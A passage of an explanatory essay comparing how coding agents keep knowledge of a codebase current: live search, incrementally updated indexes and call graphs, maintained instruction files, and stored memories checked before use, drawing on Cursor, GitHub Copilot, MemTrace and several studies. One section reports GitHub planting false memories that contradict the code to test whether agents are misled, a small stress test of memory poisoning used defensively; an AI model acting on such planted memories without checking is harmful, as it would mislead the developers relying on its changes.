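The usual objection to live search is that the agent has to rediscover the same things in each session. If someone asks next week why Madrid's invoices show the wrong hour, a new session has to work out again how the program handles time zones. Common names add to the work. A search for `data` or `result` in a large repository returns hundreds of lines, as Vadim's blog observes, and the agent has to read them or spend more steps narrowing the search. Zilliz's *Why I'm Against Claude Code's Grep-Only Retrieval?* objects that this uses too many tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. Sourcegraph's *Why coding agents fail in large codebases* argues that agents with only local tools begin to struggle above roughly 400,000 lines, partly because they pick the wrong match from many. Zilliz sells a vector database and Sourcegraph sells code search,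 so both gain if readers agree, but the problem they describe is real.

Supporters of live search mostly accept its drawbacks. Cherny said it takes more time and tokens. Cline concedes that an index saves tokens and that this matters for a product sold at $20 a month, and Pash would consider one for cheap, high-volume work such as reviewing thousands of proposed changes. Latent Space's *Claude Code* put average spending on Claude Code in May 2025 at $6 a day per user, compared with $20 a month for Cursor. The $6 covers everything the agent does, so it is weak evidence of what searching alone costs.

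A better reply is that an index has costs of its own. Guo, in *Agent Retrieval Is a Cost Curve Problem*, points out that somebody has to build an index and then maintain it as the code changes, while live search costs something only when an agent asks a question. In a simple version of this argument, an index costs $B$ to build and $M$ to maintain over some period, and agents ask $q$ questions in that time. Live search is cheaper when

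$$q\,(c_\text{live} - c_\text{index}) < B + M,$$

where $c_\text{live}$ and $c_\text{index}$ are the average costs of answering one question each way. A small team with a fast-changing program may never ask enough questions to repay an index. A company with thousands of developers and a large, stable codebase could repay one quickly.

The extra work per question also depends on how much detail the request includes. In early trials for CNCF's *Benchmarking AI agent retrieval strategies on Kubernetes bug fixes* (2026), agents had both an index and a full copy of Kubernetes, a large system for running software across many machines. When a bug report named specific files, the agents skipped the index, and the testers had to tell them to use it.

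Wording is a harder problem, as Cursor's authentication example showed. If the clinic's reminder code had been in a function called `notify_upcoming` in `jobs/outreach.py`, step 1 would have returned nothing. Vadim's blog gives the example of a team renaming the function `createD1HttpClient` to `buildGatewayClient`. A search for the old name fails, but embeddings would probably lead to the new one.

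Offnote replies that code has many other links, such as imports, tests, constants and error messages. If the program's text is in the repository, the agent could search for a phrase from the reminder that patients received. For a renamed function, it could search Git's history for the commit that removed the old name. An empty result gives the agent a reason to take these extra steps, but a partial result doesn't. If `jobs/reminders.py` sends the text messages and `jobs/outreach.py` sends the same reminders by email, the agent in the example would fix the first file, see its tests pass and stop, and patients in Madrid would still get their emails an hour late.

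## The case for an index that follows every change

A search by meaning would probably have found both of the clinic's reminder files, because the code in `jobs/outreach.py` does the same job under another name. People who favour an index accept that an outdated one misleads agents, but they blame slow updating. A typical commit changes a handful of files out of thousands. If software can find those files quickly and redo only the work that depends on them, the effort of updating the index depends on the size of the change and hardly at all on the size of the codebase. The index could then catch up with the code within seconds or minutes, which would answer Anthropic's complaint about indexes that run days or weeks behind. How well this works depends on what the index contains.

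### Finding the changed files with a Merkle tree

Cursor's embedding index, which the company has been winding down, shows how little work updating can take. Stribling describes the design in *Securely indexing large codebases*. The code is on the user's machine and the index is on Cursor's server, so Cursor needs a quick way to find where the two differ. It uses a Merkle tree, in which every file has a hash of its contents and every folder has a hash computed from the hashes of the items inside it. Editing a file changes only its own hash and those of the folders above it, up to the root.

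This toy version uses two-digit hashes so it can be worked by hand. A folder's hash is the last two digits of the sum of its first item's hash times 1, its second's times 2 and its third's times 3. The table shows part of the clinic's program before and after a developer edits `utils/dates.py`.

| Item | Server's hash | User's hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| `bookings/forms.py` | 58 | 58 |
| `bookings/models.py` | 31 | 31 |
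| `bookings/` | 58 + 62 = 120, so 20 | 20 |
| `jobs/outreach.py` | 44 | 44 |
| `jobs/reminders.py` | 17 | 17 |
| `jobs/` | 44 + 34 = 78 | 78 |
| `utils/dates.py` | 62 | 93 |
| `utils/text.py` | 26 | 26 |
| `utils/` | 62 + 52 = 114, so 14 | 93 + 52 = 145, so 45 |
| Root | 20 + 156 + 42 = 218, so 18 | 20 + 156 + 135 = 311, so 11 |

The comparison starts at the root and works down:

1. The roots are 18 and 11, so something has changed.
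2. The hashes for `bookings/` and `jobs/` match, so Cursor skips everything inside them. The hashes for `utils/` differ.
3. Inside `utils/`, only `dates.py` differs, so Cursor processes that file again.

This took six comparisons for six files, which saves nothing, but the tree does save work in large projects. In a project of 50,000 files, the file names and hashes alone come to about 3.2 MB, or 64 bytes per file, and without the tree Cursor would have to transfer all of that at every update. If the files sat in an even tree, with three levels and 37 items in each folder, finding one edited file would take 112 comparisons and about 7 kB of data. Real folders are less even, but the first few comparisons still rule out most of the tree.

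The same procedure handles new and deleted files. Cursor adds a file to the index if only the user has it, and removes it if only the server has it. A module that the team deleted therefore disappears from the search results at the next update.

### Recomputing only the changed pieces

After finding a changed file, Cursor splits it into chunks that follow the structure of the code and computes an embedding for each chunk. Computing embeddings is the most computationally demanding step, so Cursor caches them by the text of the chunk. If `utils/dates.py` splits into twelve chunks and the edit touched only `parse_time`, Cursor reuses eleven cached embeddings and computes one. The cache should also let Cursor handle branch switches with little computation, because switching back restores text that it has already processed.

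Cursor does this work in the background, and until it finishes, a search can still return the old `parse_time`. According to Cursor's documentation, updates run about every five minutes, so an agent that edits a function and searches for it a minute later may find the version from before the edit. The tree makes each check take little enough computation to run more often, but a company still has to decide how often to run it.

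The first index takes much longer to build than any later update. It can take hours for a very large repository, and search by meaning only becomes available once 80% of the work is done. Stribling reports that copies of a codebase within the same organisation are 92% similar on average, so Cursor lets a new user start from a colleague's index.

The user's machine computes its Merkle tree and condenses the file hashes into a single value, called a similarity hash. Cursor compares this value with those of the team's other indexes to find one suitable for copying. If the best match is close enough, the server copies that index in the background and lets the user search the original until the copy is ready.

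The colleague's index may cover files that the new user doesn't have or isn't allowed to see. To prevent leaks, the user's machine uploads its full Merkle tree, and the server drops any search result whose file hash isn't in the tree. Stribling calls these hashes content proofs because nobody can compute a file's hash without having the file.

The filter also protects against outdated results. If the colleague's `utils/dates.py` still contains the old `parse_time`, its hash differs from that of the new user's copy, so the server drops it. Until the background update reaches the new user's version, the file is missing from the results, which is safer than returning the old version.

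Sharing an index cut the wait before the first search from 7.87 seconds to about half a second for the median repository. At the 99th percentile, where repositories are largest, the wait fell from just over four hours to 21 seconds.

### Comparing updated embeddings with a full rebuild

A fast update is only useful if it produces the same index as a full rebuild. In *CodeNib*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this on their own system, which builds a text index, embeddings and a graph of links between functions for the same commit. They took five consecutive commits from each of eight repositories, updated the embeddings after each commit and then built a second set from scratch. The two sets matched only if they contained the same pieces of code with the same embeddings and returned the same top ten results in the same order.

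The updated embeddings matched on 28 of the 31 commits that changed relevant code. On eight more repositories, they matched on 27 of 30. Where they matched, the median update was 25 times faster than a rebuild in the first group and 40 times faster in the second.

The mismatches were small and unlikely to mislead an agent much. Three updates in the first group, all to Rust code, had the right pieces and embeddings but returned slightly different search results. The three in the second group all came from Nushell, another Rust project. Their updated indexes kept some documents that a rebuild left out, because a rule for skipping certain directories worked differently when the software processed one file at a time. Those indexes gave the same answers as the rebuilt ones to all 32 sample queries, so a test that only ran searches would have missed the difference.

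This problem rarely arises for the text index, which took a median of 0.81 seconds to build, so CodeNib rebuilds it. However, the system updates its indexes separately, so one can temporarily match the new commit while another still matches the old one.

### Why links between functions are harder to update

An agent can use a graph of calls and references to find every caller of a function. An edit in one file can change the links this graph records for another file, whereas a function's embedding depends only on that function's text.

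Suppose `jobs/reminders.py` creates an `SmsMessage` and calls its `send` method. `SmsMessage` inherits that method from `Message`, a more general class in `messages/base.py`, so the graph links the call to that file. A developer then gives `SmsMessage` its own `send` method in `messages/sms.py`. The reminders now use the new method, so the link recorded for `jobs/reminders.py` is wrong, even though that file and its hash haven't changed.

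Edits also move code around. Adding two lines at the top of a file shifts every function below, so the graph has the wrong line numbers for functions that nobody edited.

Changes can also come from outside the repository. In *Beyond Repository Boundaries*, Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues (2026) build a graph that includes the source code of the libraries a project uses, at the versions the project specifies, so the agent can see which functions those versions provide. But when a developer upgrades a library by editing one line of `requirements.txt`, the software has to replace that library's whole part of the graph.

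The simplest update rule processes only the files that changed. *LARGER* (Hu, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph to add related files to the results of an agent's ordinary text searches. When the code moves to a new commit, it removes entries for files that no longer exist, reparses and relinks the changed files, and keeps everything else. In a test on three large Python repositories, updates took a median of 53 to 81 milliseconds, compared with 51 to 254 seconds for a rebuild.

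Those times probably make the method look better than it is. The test counted only files present at one commit and absent at the other, so it apparently left out files that were edited between the two, which is the kind of change most commits make. The rule as Hu and colleagues describe it would also keep the wrong link in the reminders example, because `jobs/reminders.py` itself did not change.

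*SemanticForge* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a graph to help generate code. When code changes, the system starts from the changed functions and follows the graph to whatever depends on them. A change to a function's arguments or types affects its callers, while a change to its inner workings usually doesn't. The system removes the affected entries, extracts the changed code again and merges the result into the graph. It marks calls to a changed function as pending and updates each one only when a query needs it. For a function with 100 callers, this postpones 98% of the updates.

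These updates took 0.52 seconds for commits that changed 5 to 20 files, while a rebuild took 12.7 seconds. When the researchers switched the updates off, the accuracy of the generated code fell by 4.1% after 30 days and by 12.7% after 100 commits.

Zhang and colleagues also sketch a proof that an updated graph is always equivalent to a rebuilt one. The proof assumes that the software finds everything a change affects, but the software looks for dependents in the old graph, where a new file has none. If a new `dates.py` takes the place of a library module, it could therefore redirect existing calls that the update misses, just as a build can miss a change to an undeclared dependency.

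### Updates that finish without an error and are wrong

CodeNib's graph relies largely on language servers and similar analysis tools. Yu and colleagues tested two ways of updating it. File replacement discards everything recorded for a changed file, then reconnects the file to the graph. Symbol-level repair uses the list of changed lines to sort the file's functions into deleted, affected, moved, unchanged and added. This method keeps links that are still valid, corrects the line numbers of code that only moved, and queries the language server about the rest. In a small example from the paper, file replacement makes nine language server requests and symbol-level repair makes five.

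The researchers again compared each updated graph with one built from scratch. To match, the two had to agree on every function, link and line number, and on lookups in the changed files. In the first group of repositories, symbol-level repair produced a matching graph for all 15 commits in Go and Python projects, but for none of the 18 in Rust, TypeScript and JavaScript projects.

This suggested repairing the graph for Go and Python and rebuilding it for the other languages. The researchers then tested this policy on repositories they had not used before. All 24 repairs of Go and Python code finished without an error, but only 13 of the resulting graphs matched those from a rebuild.

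| Repository | Language | Commits that changed code | Symbol-level repair matched | File replacement matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugo | Go | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Astropy | Python | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Matplotlib | Python | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Terraform | Go | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Prometheus | Go | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| SymPy | Python | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The test was so strict that one wrong line number could make a graph fail. No graph passed in the first group's Rust, TypeScript and JavaScript projects, but the median score for agreement on links there was still above 97%. The updates also ran one after another, so a mistake at SymPy's first commit could have made the next four fail.

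A rebuild is not a perfect standard either, because the tools that produce call graphs don't always give the same result for the same code, though in principle they should. When the researchers built the graph twice, the two versions differed in 5 of 28 cases. Of the 11 failed repairs, 4 were at commits where the two rebuilds also differed. The rebuilds matched for the other 7, so the repair itself probably caused those failures.

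An update's success message therefore shows only that the program ran to the end. The build tool Make also reported success when the clinic's letters kept the old appointment length. A system that relied on the update's message would have given agents all 11 mismatched graphs.

An agent would have little chance of noticing a caller missing from the graph. If the graph lists two of the three callers of `parse_time`, the agent changes those two and cannot tell from the list that a third exists. A text search for `parse_time(` before finishing would usually find it. An agent can therefore use the graph to navigate the code and search the current files before relying on a list being complete.

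Yu and colleagues recommend testing each repository separately and using repair only where it matches a rebuild. On their evidence, Hugo and Astropy would qualify and SymPy would not. Repair could still fail on the sixth update after five good ones, so a team would have to repeat the test from time to time. A periodic rebuild would also remove any errors that had built up since the last one.

Accurate links are also slow to update. Under the policy for Go and Python, an update took about four minutes on average, compared with about eleven for a rebuild. A busy team can make several commits in four minutes. LARGER and SemanticForge are far faster, but their timing tests did not check whether the updated graphs were correct. The case for an index that follows every change is therefore strong for text and embeddings but much weaker for graphs.

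### When the index is in the model's weights

A model can also serve as the index. Sharma, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping Code-Aware LLMs Fresh*, trained models to answer questions about a repository with the exact paths of the files a developer should open. The models answer from what they learned in training, without searching. Nobody can update such an index by comparing hashes, because no particular part of the weights corresponds to a particular file. The researchers compared three alternatives:

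- **Full retraining.** Train the model again on the latest version of the code.
- **Changes in the prompt.** Leave the weights alone and add recent changes to the prompt, either as raw diffs, which list the changed lines, or as English summaries of three to five sentences per file.
- **Incremental fine-tuning.** Train the existing model a little further on questions about changed files, mixed with older questions so that it doesn't forget the rest of the code.

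Renamed files complicate training and scoring. In the paper's example, `flask/app.py` has moved to `src/flask/app.py`, and a model trained earlier may still give the old path. The researchers use Git's history to build a table that maps old paths to new ones and marks deleted files. When scoring, they convert an answer of `flask/app.py` to the new path and count it as correct. A path to a deleted file gets no credit. The training data for incremental fine-tuning uses only current paths and leaves out old questions about changed files, so the model doesn't learn two locations for the same file.

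This scoring separates a model that has forgotten where something is from one that only remembers its old name. The old name is still a problem for an agent, because opening `flask/app.py` produces an error. In a separate test, the Forgetting Probe, the researchers turn the table off and count how often the model gives old paths. A tool could apply the table to the model's answers before the agent uses them, which would fix renamed paths without training.

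For Flask, a Python web framework, the researchers started with a model about ten commits out of date. They asked it 48 questions, half about changed files and half about unchanged ones, and counted an answer as correct only if it named exactly the right files.

| Method | Correct answers out of 48 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 26 | 54% |
| Raw diffs in the prompt | 32 | 67% |
| English summaries in the prompt | 30 | 63% |
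| Fine-tuning on 96 new and 96 old examples | 13 | 27% |
| Fine-tuning on 96 new and 144 old examples | 31 | 65% |
| Fine-tuning on 96 new and 192 old examples | 36 | 75% |

Fine-tuning gave both the best and the worst result, depending on how many old examples the researchers included. With so few questions, the differences between the middle rows mean little. On a separate set of 24 questions, all about changed files, raw diffs in the prompt raised the number of correct answers from 13 to 21, and English summaries raised it to 19.

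Sharma and colleagues found that, across their four repositories, English summaries work better than raw diffs as the number of commits grows, because long diffs fill the prompt with unimportant changes. They recommend full retraining when accuracy on new code matters most, although it takes the most time and computing power.

Of the three methods, only adding changes to the prompt can easily keep up with every commit. But the list of changes grows with each commit, and the model has to process it again for every question. Fine-tuning avoids the long prompt, but the model has to be tested after every round. The run with equal numbers of new and old examples produced a working model, and only testing it on the 48 questions showed that it gave half as many correct answers as the model it was meant to update.

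## The case for written instructions maintained like code

Even an index updated with every change contains only what is in the code. Suppose the clinic never deletes cancelled bookings because its insurer audits them. An agent asked to speed up the bookings table will find millions of old rows that no screen displays, and nothing in the program explains why they are there, so somebody has to write the reason down. Supporters of written instructions think much of what a team knows is missing from the code in the same way. They accept that documents go out of date, so they think teams should maintain them the way they maintain code.

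In 2026 Meta described a data-processing system of more than 4,100 files where two configuration modes use different field names for the same operation. Swapping the names produces wrong output without an error. Dozens of values labelled "deprecated" must stay in the code because the format of existing data depends on them, and an agent that sees only the label may well delete them. Meta documented more than 50 such patterns, which its agents found by reading every file. The richest source was comments in the code, so at least some of this knowledge was already in the repository, but scattered where few would look.

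The case for written instructions is stronger when most of the existing code follows a pattern the team is replacing. In the clinic's half-finished switch from `DEFAULT_ZONE` to `clinic.timezone`, the forty old calls still outnumber the new ones, and an agent can learn which to copy only from a sentence such as "new code uses `clinic.timezone`". *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) describes a similar rule in a real project, which banned imports of a user-interface library that the team was removing. The code broke the rule in 132 places when the rule was written and in 74 places later.

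Procedures and design decisions can also take many files to reconstruct. *Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes building a 108,000-line multiplayer game with Claude Code, guided by 34 specification documents. One explains that permanent player data goes to disk and temporary data stays in memory, because a mix-up can make a temporary bonus permanent. That document came up in 74 sessions, agents followed it in five later features, and no bugs in saving appeared. The project had one developer and no comparison, so it is unknown how many bugs would have appeared without the document.

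### What teams write and how they edit it

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues labelled 332 instruction files by hand. Testing, implementation and architecture were common topics. The files also covered the development process, such as how to write commits, in 65% of cases, and gave commands for building and running the program in 63%. Only about 15% mentioned security, and about 15% mentioned performance. Median length ranged from 336 words for Codex files to 535 for Copilot files.

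Much of what a coding agent needs to know is already in the repository. Build scripts often contain the test command, and anyone can list the folders. The case for writing things down is strongest for reasons and conventions, but the typical instruction file also copies many facts from the code, and those go out of date when the code changes.

Developers often revise these files. They changed 67% of the Claude Code files and about 60% of the files for other tools in more than one commit, with commits typically one to three days apart. The median edit to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while the median deletion was under 15 words for every tool. Of 100 later commits the researchers labelled, 66 added instructions, 32 corrected existing ones and 19 removed some.

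Frequent edits don't ensure that an instruction file is correct (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026), since editors may not reread the old lines. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse et al., 2026) traces three real lines that became outdated when code moved. In one project, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, the file went through 13 more edits with the outdated line still in it.

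### How often the references are stale

Researchers measured this problem in README files before coding agents were common. In *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* (2022), Tan, Wagner and Treude built a checker called DOCER and found that most of the popular GitHub projects they studied had contained a reference to deleted code at some point, and that such references usually survived for years. A follow-up, *Wait, wasn't that code here before?* (2023), found that 28.9% of the top 1,000 projects had at least one outdated reference.

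Treude and Baltes ran DOCER without modification on 612 instruction files from 356 repositories:

1. DOCER uses text patterns to pick out anything in the current file that looks like a function, path, constant or other code element. This gave 29,454 candidates.
2. It searches for each candidate in the code as it stood when the instruction file was first committed, leaving out READMEs and other instruction files. It found 18,048.
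3. It searches again in the current code. Of the 18,048, it no longer found 230, or 1.27%, and it flagged these as stale.

The flags fell in 82 repositories, or 23.0%. This percentage is higher than the error rate per reference because the average repository had about 51 verified references, any of which could be flagged. Stale references were clustered, with one flag in the median affected repository and 20 in the worst. If they had been spread evenly, nearly half of the repositories would have had one.

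DOCER misses some stale references, which makes these figures too low, and raises some false alarms, which makes them too high. Suppose a team has had an instruction file since March, adds a function in May, mentions it in the file and deletes the function in July. Neither search finds the function, so DOCER discards the name as noise and misses the stale reference. This could happen often, since instruction files grow mainly by additions. The false alarms arise because DOCER's patterns match ordinary English words that once appeared in the code. When one of the researchers inspected 50 flags, 32 were genuine, 12 were false alarms and 6 were unclear. At that rate, about 0.8% of the references were actually stale. The share of affected repositories would fall too, but to no less than about 15% if the false alarms were spread at random.

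Ghimire and Damian took a much larger sample, but they checked only file and folder paths and also counted paths that had never existed.

| | Treude and Baltes | Ghimire and Damian |
|---|---|---|
| References checked | 18,048 code elements | 41,090 paths |
| Flagged | 1.27% | 5.3% |
| Genuine among inspected flags | 32 of 50 | 76 of 180 |
| Estimated real errors | 0.8%, all stale | 2.2%, of which about 1 point stale |

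The two estimates of stale references are close, given how differently the researchers got them. An estimated 3.5% of the paths in READMEs were wrong, so instruction files seem no worse than ordinary documentation.

Ghimire and Damian also followed 44,732 paths that were correct when written. About 1 in 100 went stale per month, so a file with the median of nine paths would have one go stale roughly every eleven months. The rate may well be lower for older paths, because those that went stale did so a median of 20 days after they were written. Developers or agents fixed 61% of the stale paths, most of them in the same commit that moved the code. The rest had been wrong for a median of 59 days when the study ended. Most projects in the study had used instruction files for only a few months, so these figures are weak evidence about a three-year-old file.

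### Rules that were broken from the start

Instruction files do worse on rules about which parts of a program may import which. Of the 184 such rules that Ghimire and Damian could check, 33 were already violated by the code on the day they were written. For 26 of those 33, all the violating imports were older than the project's first instruction file.

These rules never matched the code, so they are not stale. Several describe a migration, like the clinic's move to `clinic.timezone`, and correctly state what new code should do, but few files mark them as goals. Ghimire and Damian suggest writing down the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change, so that an agent that finds 107 imports of a forbidden library has some explanation for them.

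### Methods of upkeep

Maintaining documents like code starts with checking them when the code changes. Many teams use continuous integration, a service that automatically runs tests on every pull request (a proposed change that colleagues can review before it is merged). *Wait, wasn't that code here before?* describes a version of DOCER that runs this way, and Treude and Baltes point out that a team can do the same with two ordinary text searches. People tend to fix a stale path in the commit that causes it or leave it for months, so a warning is most useful while the developer still remembers what moved.

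A stored content hash can catch changes that a search for names misses. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a document that stores a hash of the material it covers, so any change to that material shows up. Like a hash attached to a memory, this check also flags harmless edits, and after enough false alarms people may start updating the hash without rereading the document.

Vasilopoulos links specifications to code more loosely. A table lists which source files belong to each part of the game. At the start of each session, a script reads the recent commits and adds a warning to the agent's context window if a part's code has changed but its specification hasn't. In sessions that affected a specification, updating it took about five minutes, and reviewing all the documents every two weeks took another 30 to 45 minutes. Altogether this took one or two hours a week, a significant amount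 of time for a part-time project, though the documents were unusually long, at 24% of the length of the code.

Meta uses agents to maintain its instruction files. More than 50 specialised agents wrote and reviewed 59 files of 25 to 35 lines each, covering commands, the few most important files, patterns that are easy to miss and links to related files. An agent loads a file only when it is relevant. Every few weeks, automated jobs check the paths, look for undocumented areas, rerun the reviewing agents and repair stale references. The reviewers' average score rose from 3.65 to 4.20 out of 5 over three rounds, but the reviewers were agents too, so the score is weak evidence that the files are correct. Paths can also go stale between checks. In Ghimire and Damian's data, about a third of the paths that went stale did so within a week of being written.

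In *Harness engineering* (2026), Lopopolo describes an internal OpenAI product of about a million lines, all written by Codex. The team began with one large AGENTS.md, which Lopopolo says "rots instantly". Agents couldn't tell which rules still applied, people stopped maintaining the file, and a single block of text was hard to check automatically. The team replaced it with a map of about 100 lines that points to a folder of separate documents. Automated checks test whether these documents are current and correctly linked. A recurring "doc-gardening" agent also looks for passages that no longer match how the code behaves and opens pull requests to correct them.

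When a document isn't enough, Lopopolo's team turns the rule into a linter, a program that checks code for forbidden patterns. One set of linters enforces the order in which layers of the product may depend on each other. The error messages explain how to fix the problem, so an agent gets the instruction when it breaks the rule. Linter rules can also become outdated, but an outdated one is hard to overlook because it blocks somebody's work. The team had used these methods for only five months and says it doesn't know how coherent the design will remain over years.

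Automated repair can also make correct instructions wrong. If an agent compares the clinic's instructions with the code, it will find a rule to use `clinic.timezone` and forty calls that don't. It could mistake the rule for a stale line and change it to recommend `DEFAULT_ZONE`, so that the instructions contradict the migration. To decide whether to change the code or the instructions, the agent has to know what the team intended, which is often what the document was supposed to record.

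### What the checks miss

Advice about a path can be wrong even when the path exists. In one of the two incidents Vasilopoulos reports, a specification for combat described fields that an earlier change had replaced with a new system for computing players' statistics. An agent followed the specification and calculated damage through the old code. The result looked correct, and only testing revealed the mistake. A search for missing names would probably have found nothing, because the old code evidently still worked.

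How much a check can catch depends on the kind of statement, as these lines from the clinic's instruction file illustrate:

| Line | Possible check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| "Reminders are in `jobs/reminders.py`" | Look for the file | The email reminders, which are in another file |
| "Test reminders with `pytest tests/jobs`" | Run the command and count the tests | Tests that somebody has moved elsewhere |
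| "`parse_time` needs a time zone" | Compare a hash of the function | A change in a function that `parse_time` calls |
| "Only `bookings/` may write to the bookings table" | Use a linter to check imports | Code that sends commands to the database directly |
| "Keep cancelled bookings because the insurer audits them" | None | A new insurer with different rules |

Knowledge like that in the last line is the best reason for written instructions, and no program can check it against the repository.

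### Whether an outdated document is worse than none

Meta's post asserts that "Context that decays is worse than no context at all," but its only relevant measurement did not include outdated documents. In that preliminary test on six tasks, agents with the new, current files used about 40% fewer tool calls than agents without them. Lopopolo's account rests on the team's experience. Vasilopoulos offers two incidents, both caught in the same session. Even without the combat specification, an agent might have found the old code and used it.

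Two experiments test the claim more directly, and their results differ because they tested different kinds of instruction. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave agents a written coding standard that matched good existing code, a standard that prescribed a worse practice, or no standard. Agents chose the better practice in 100% of the scored decisions with the matching standard, 33% with no standard and 0% with the worse one. The researchers wrote the bad standard themselves and had not planned the comparison in advance. Still, the result fits other evidence that agents usually follow an instruction file over the code, although Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, found that adding one sentence can reverse this.

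Mehtiyev and colleagues used real outdated lines instead: a test command, the location of some code and a procedure for adding a component. They left each line stale, corrected it or removed it, and had agents fix bugs in 732 runs. The agents fixed nearly every bug in all three conditions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about 7.8 tool calls with either the stale test command or no command, and about 5.8 with the corrected one, so correcting the line was better than deleting it. With the other two lines, the researchers couldn't detect a difference in effort.

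An agent usually discovers that a path is dead when it tries to use it, but code that follows an old convention can run and pass its tests. The claim that outdated context is worse than none therefore has some support for conventions and little for paths and commands. The claim also applies to single lines, not whole files. If about 1% of a file's references are stale, deleting the file would also remove the 99% that are current.

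Unfortunately, conventions are also the lines that are hardest to check by searching for names and paths. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends giving each instruction an owner, a reason, an event that triggers a review and a condition for deleting it. The clinic could add "Delete this line when nothing uses `DEFAULT_ZONE`" to its time-zone rule, and a text search could test that condition after every commit. A new insurance contract would trigger a review of the rule about cancelled bookings, and the rule's owner would have to read the contract.

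## The case for checking stored memories before use

Maintaining written instructions takes regular effort, much of it spent rereading lines that are still correct. Supporters of checking before use would avoid most of that work. A memory can be wrong for months without doing harm if no agent uses it, so they think an agent can safely save what it learns as long as it compares each memory with the code before using it.

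Checking a stored memory can take less effort than rediscovering the information. An agent may need an hour of searching to discover that two files must change together, but it can confirm this with one look at each file. GitHub describes finding information as "hard to solve, but easy to verify". With live search, an agent must repeat the discovery in every session, while with a stored memory it only has to repeat the check. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) argues more generally that an agent should treat a recalled memory as a hypothesis until checking it against the live environment.

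### How Copilot saves and checks a fact

GitHub's coding agent, code reviewer and command-line tool share one set of memories for each repository. In GitHub's example, the reviewer notices that an experienced developer has changed the same version number in three files of one pull request. It saves this memory:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Subject | API version synchronisation |
| Fact | The client library, the server and the documentation must give the same API version |
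| Citations | The path and line number of each copy: line 12 of the client's `constants.ts`, line 8 of the server's `api.go` and line 37 of the documentation's `api-reference.md` |
| Reason | A mismatch can break the integration or cause subtle bugs |

Later sessions use it as follows:

1. The harness adds the repository's most recent memories to the prompt.
2. Before applying one, the agent opens the cited lines in the current branch, as the prompt instructs.
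3. If the lines contradict the memory or no longer exist, the agent should save a corrected version.
4. If they support it and the memory is useful, the agent should renew it.

When a less experienced developer updates only the server's version number, the reviewer can then point out the other two places.

Checking against the current branch also helps with memories from abandoned work. An agent may learn a logging convention from a branch that the team never merges, and the check should then fail on other branches. GitHub considered running a separate service to track branches, resolve conflicts and remove stale memories. It decided that the service would be complex and expensive, and that agents would still have to check memories against the code when they used them.

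In January 2026, GitHub announced that memories would expire automatically after 28 days. Under its current documentation, however, GitHub deletes a memory that has gone *unused* for 28 days, and a successful check and use may restart the timer. A memory that agents keep confirming can therefore last indefinitely. Agents originally renewed a memory by saving it again, but VS Code's documentation describes a newer method in which the agent upvotes a memory it has verified, or downvotes an outdated one and saves a replacement.

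Since May 2026 Copilot has also saved personal preferences, such as commit style, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users* (2026). The agent can't check these against code, so it judges for itself whether they still apply. Asking Copilot to forget something only downvotes the memory, so the user should also open the settings page.

### What GitHub's tests show about staleness

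GitHub first tested whether false memories would mislead its agents by planting facts that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. The agents checked the citations, noticed the contradiction and corrected the memory in every case, though GitHub doesn't say how many cases there were. This shows that agents can reject a memory when its citations plainly fail to support it. A stale memory can be harder to reject, because its citations were right when the agent saved it and may still look right.

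The second test used more realistic memories. Agents worked through older tasks in each repository and saved what they learned, and GitHub deliberately included a large share of memories from unmerged branches. With these memories, code review's precision (the share of its comments that were correct) improved by 3%, and its recall (the share of real problems it found) improved by 4%. The outdated and abandoned memories evidently didn't cancel out the benefit of the good ones. But GitHub compared checked memories with no memories, so the result doesn't show how much harm the check prevented.

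The live trial also tested the memory feature as a whole, so it doesn't show how much checking the memories helped. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests with memory and 83% without it, and 77% of feedback on review comments was positive with memory, compared with 75% without. Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, but unchecked memories might have done nearly as well or much worse. Merge rates also don't account for stale advice that reviewers missed.

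GitHub's strongest claim, made in *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026), is that because of the check "stale or inaccurate context is never used". This goes beyond what these tests show. GitHub's engineers describe prompting the agent to check, which is a weaker safeguard than software that withholds a memory until it passes.

### MemTrace's rule for old records

*MemTrace* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system for long tasks in which software decides whether an old record still applies. The system addresses what happens when an agent's context window fills up and the harness has to clear and rebuild it. Suppose an agent sees a test of the clinic's reminders fail, repairs the code and sees the test pass. After the context is rebuilt, a search of the agent's history might return the failure without the repair, and the agent would start fixing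 a bug that no longer exists.

MemTrace saves each finished piece of work, such as an edit, a diagnosis or a test result, as a sealed record that it never modifies. The record includes the state of the repository at the time and the files, symbols (such as functions) and tests it concerns. Two graphs make these records usable. One links records to each other, for example when a repair corrects an earlier edit or a test result verifies a repair. The other describes the current code. A record $\tau$ applies only if

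$$\text{aligned}(\tau, R_t) \;\text{ and not }\; \text{superseded}(\tau, m_t),$$

where $R_t$ is the current repository, including uncommitted edits, and $m_t$ is the current state of the task. The first condition requires the record's sources to match the current code. The second fails only if an explicit link marks the record as replaced, since a later record doesn't necessarily make an earlier one wrong.

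Recovery after a refresh follows these steps:

1. Before clearing the window, MemTrace saves the state of the task and moves the full records to storage, leaving short references to them.
2. It reconstructs the agent's progress from the linked records.
3. It looks for other relevant records up to two links away, and through the graph of the code. From a failing test, for example, it can reach the function under test and then any records about that function.
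4. It applies the rule to each record and restores those that pass and fit in the window.
5. If no suitable record passes, the agent reads the current file or runs the test again.

The software treats a test result as out of date after any edit to the repository, because a test may depend on code far from the function it names. It treats an observation about code as out of date only when a file, symbol or test connected to that observation changes.

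Records often remained after the code they described had changed. Of 9,226 records from one set of runs, 57% were about at least one file that changed again before the run ended. That figure includes harmless edits but misses records made false by a change in another file.

### Results with and without parts of MemTrace

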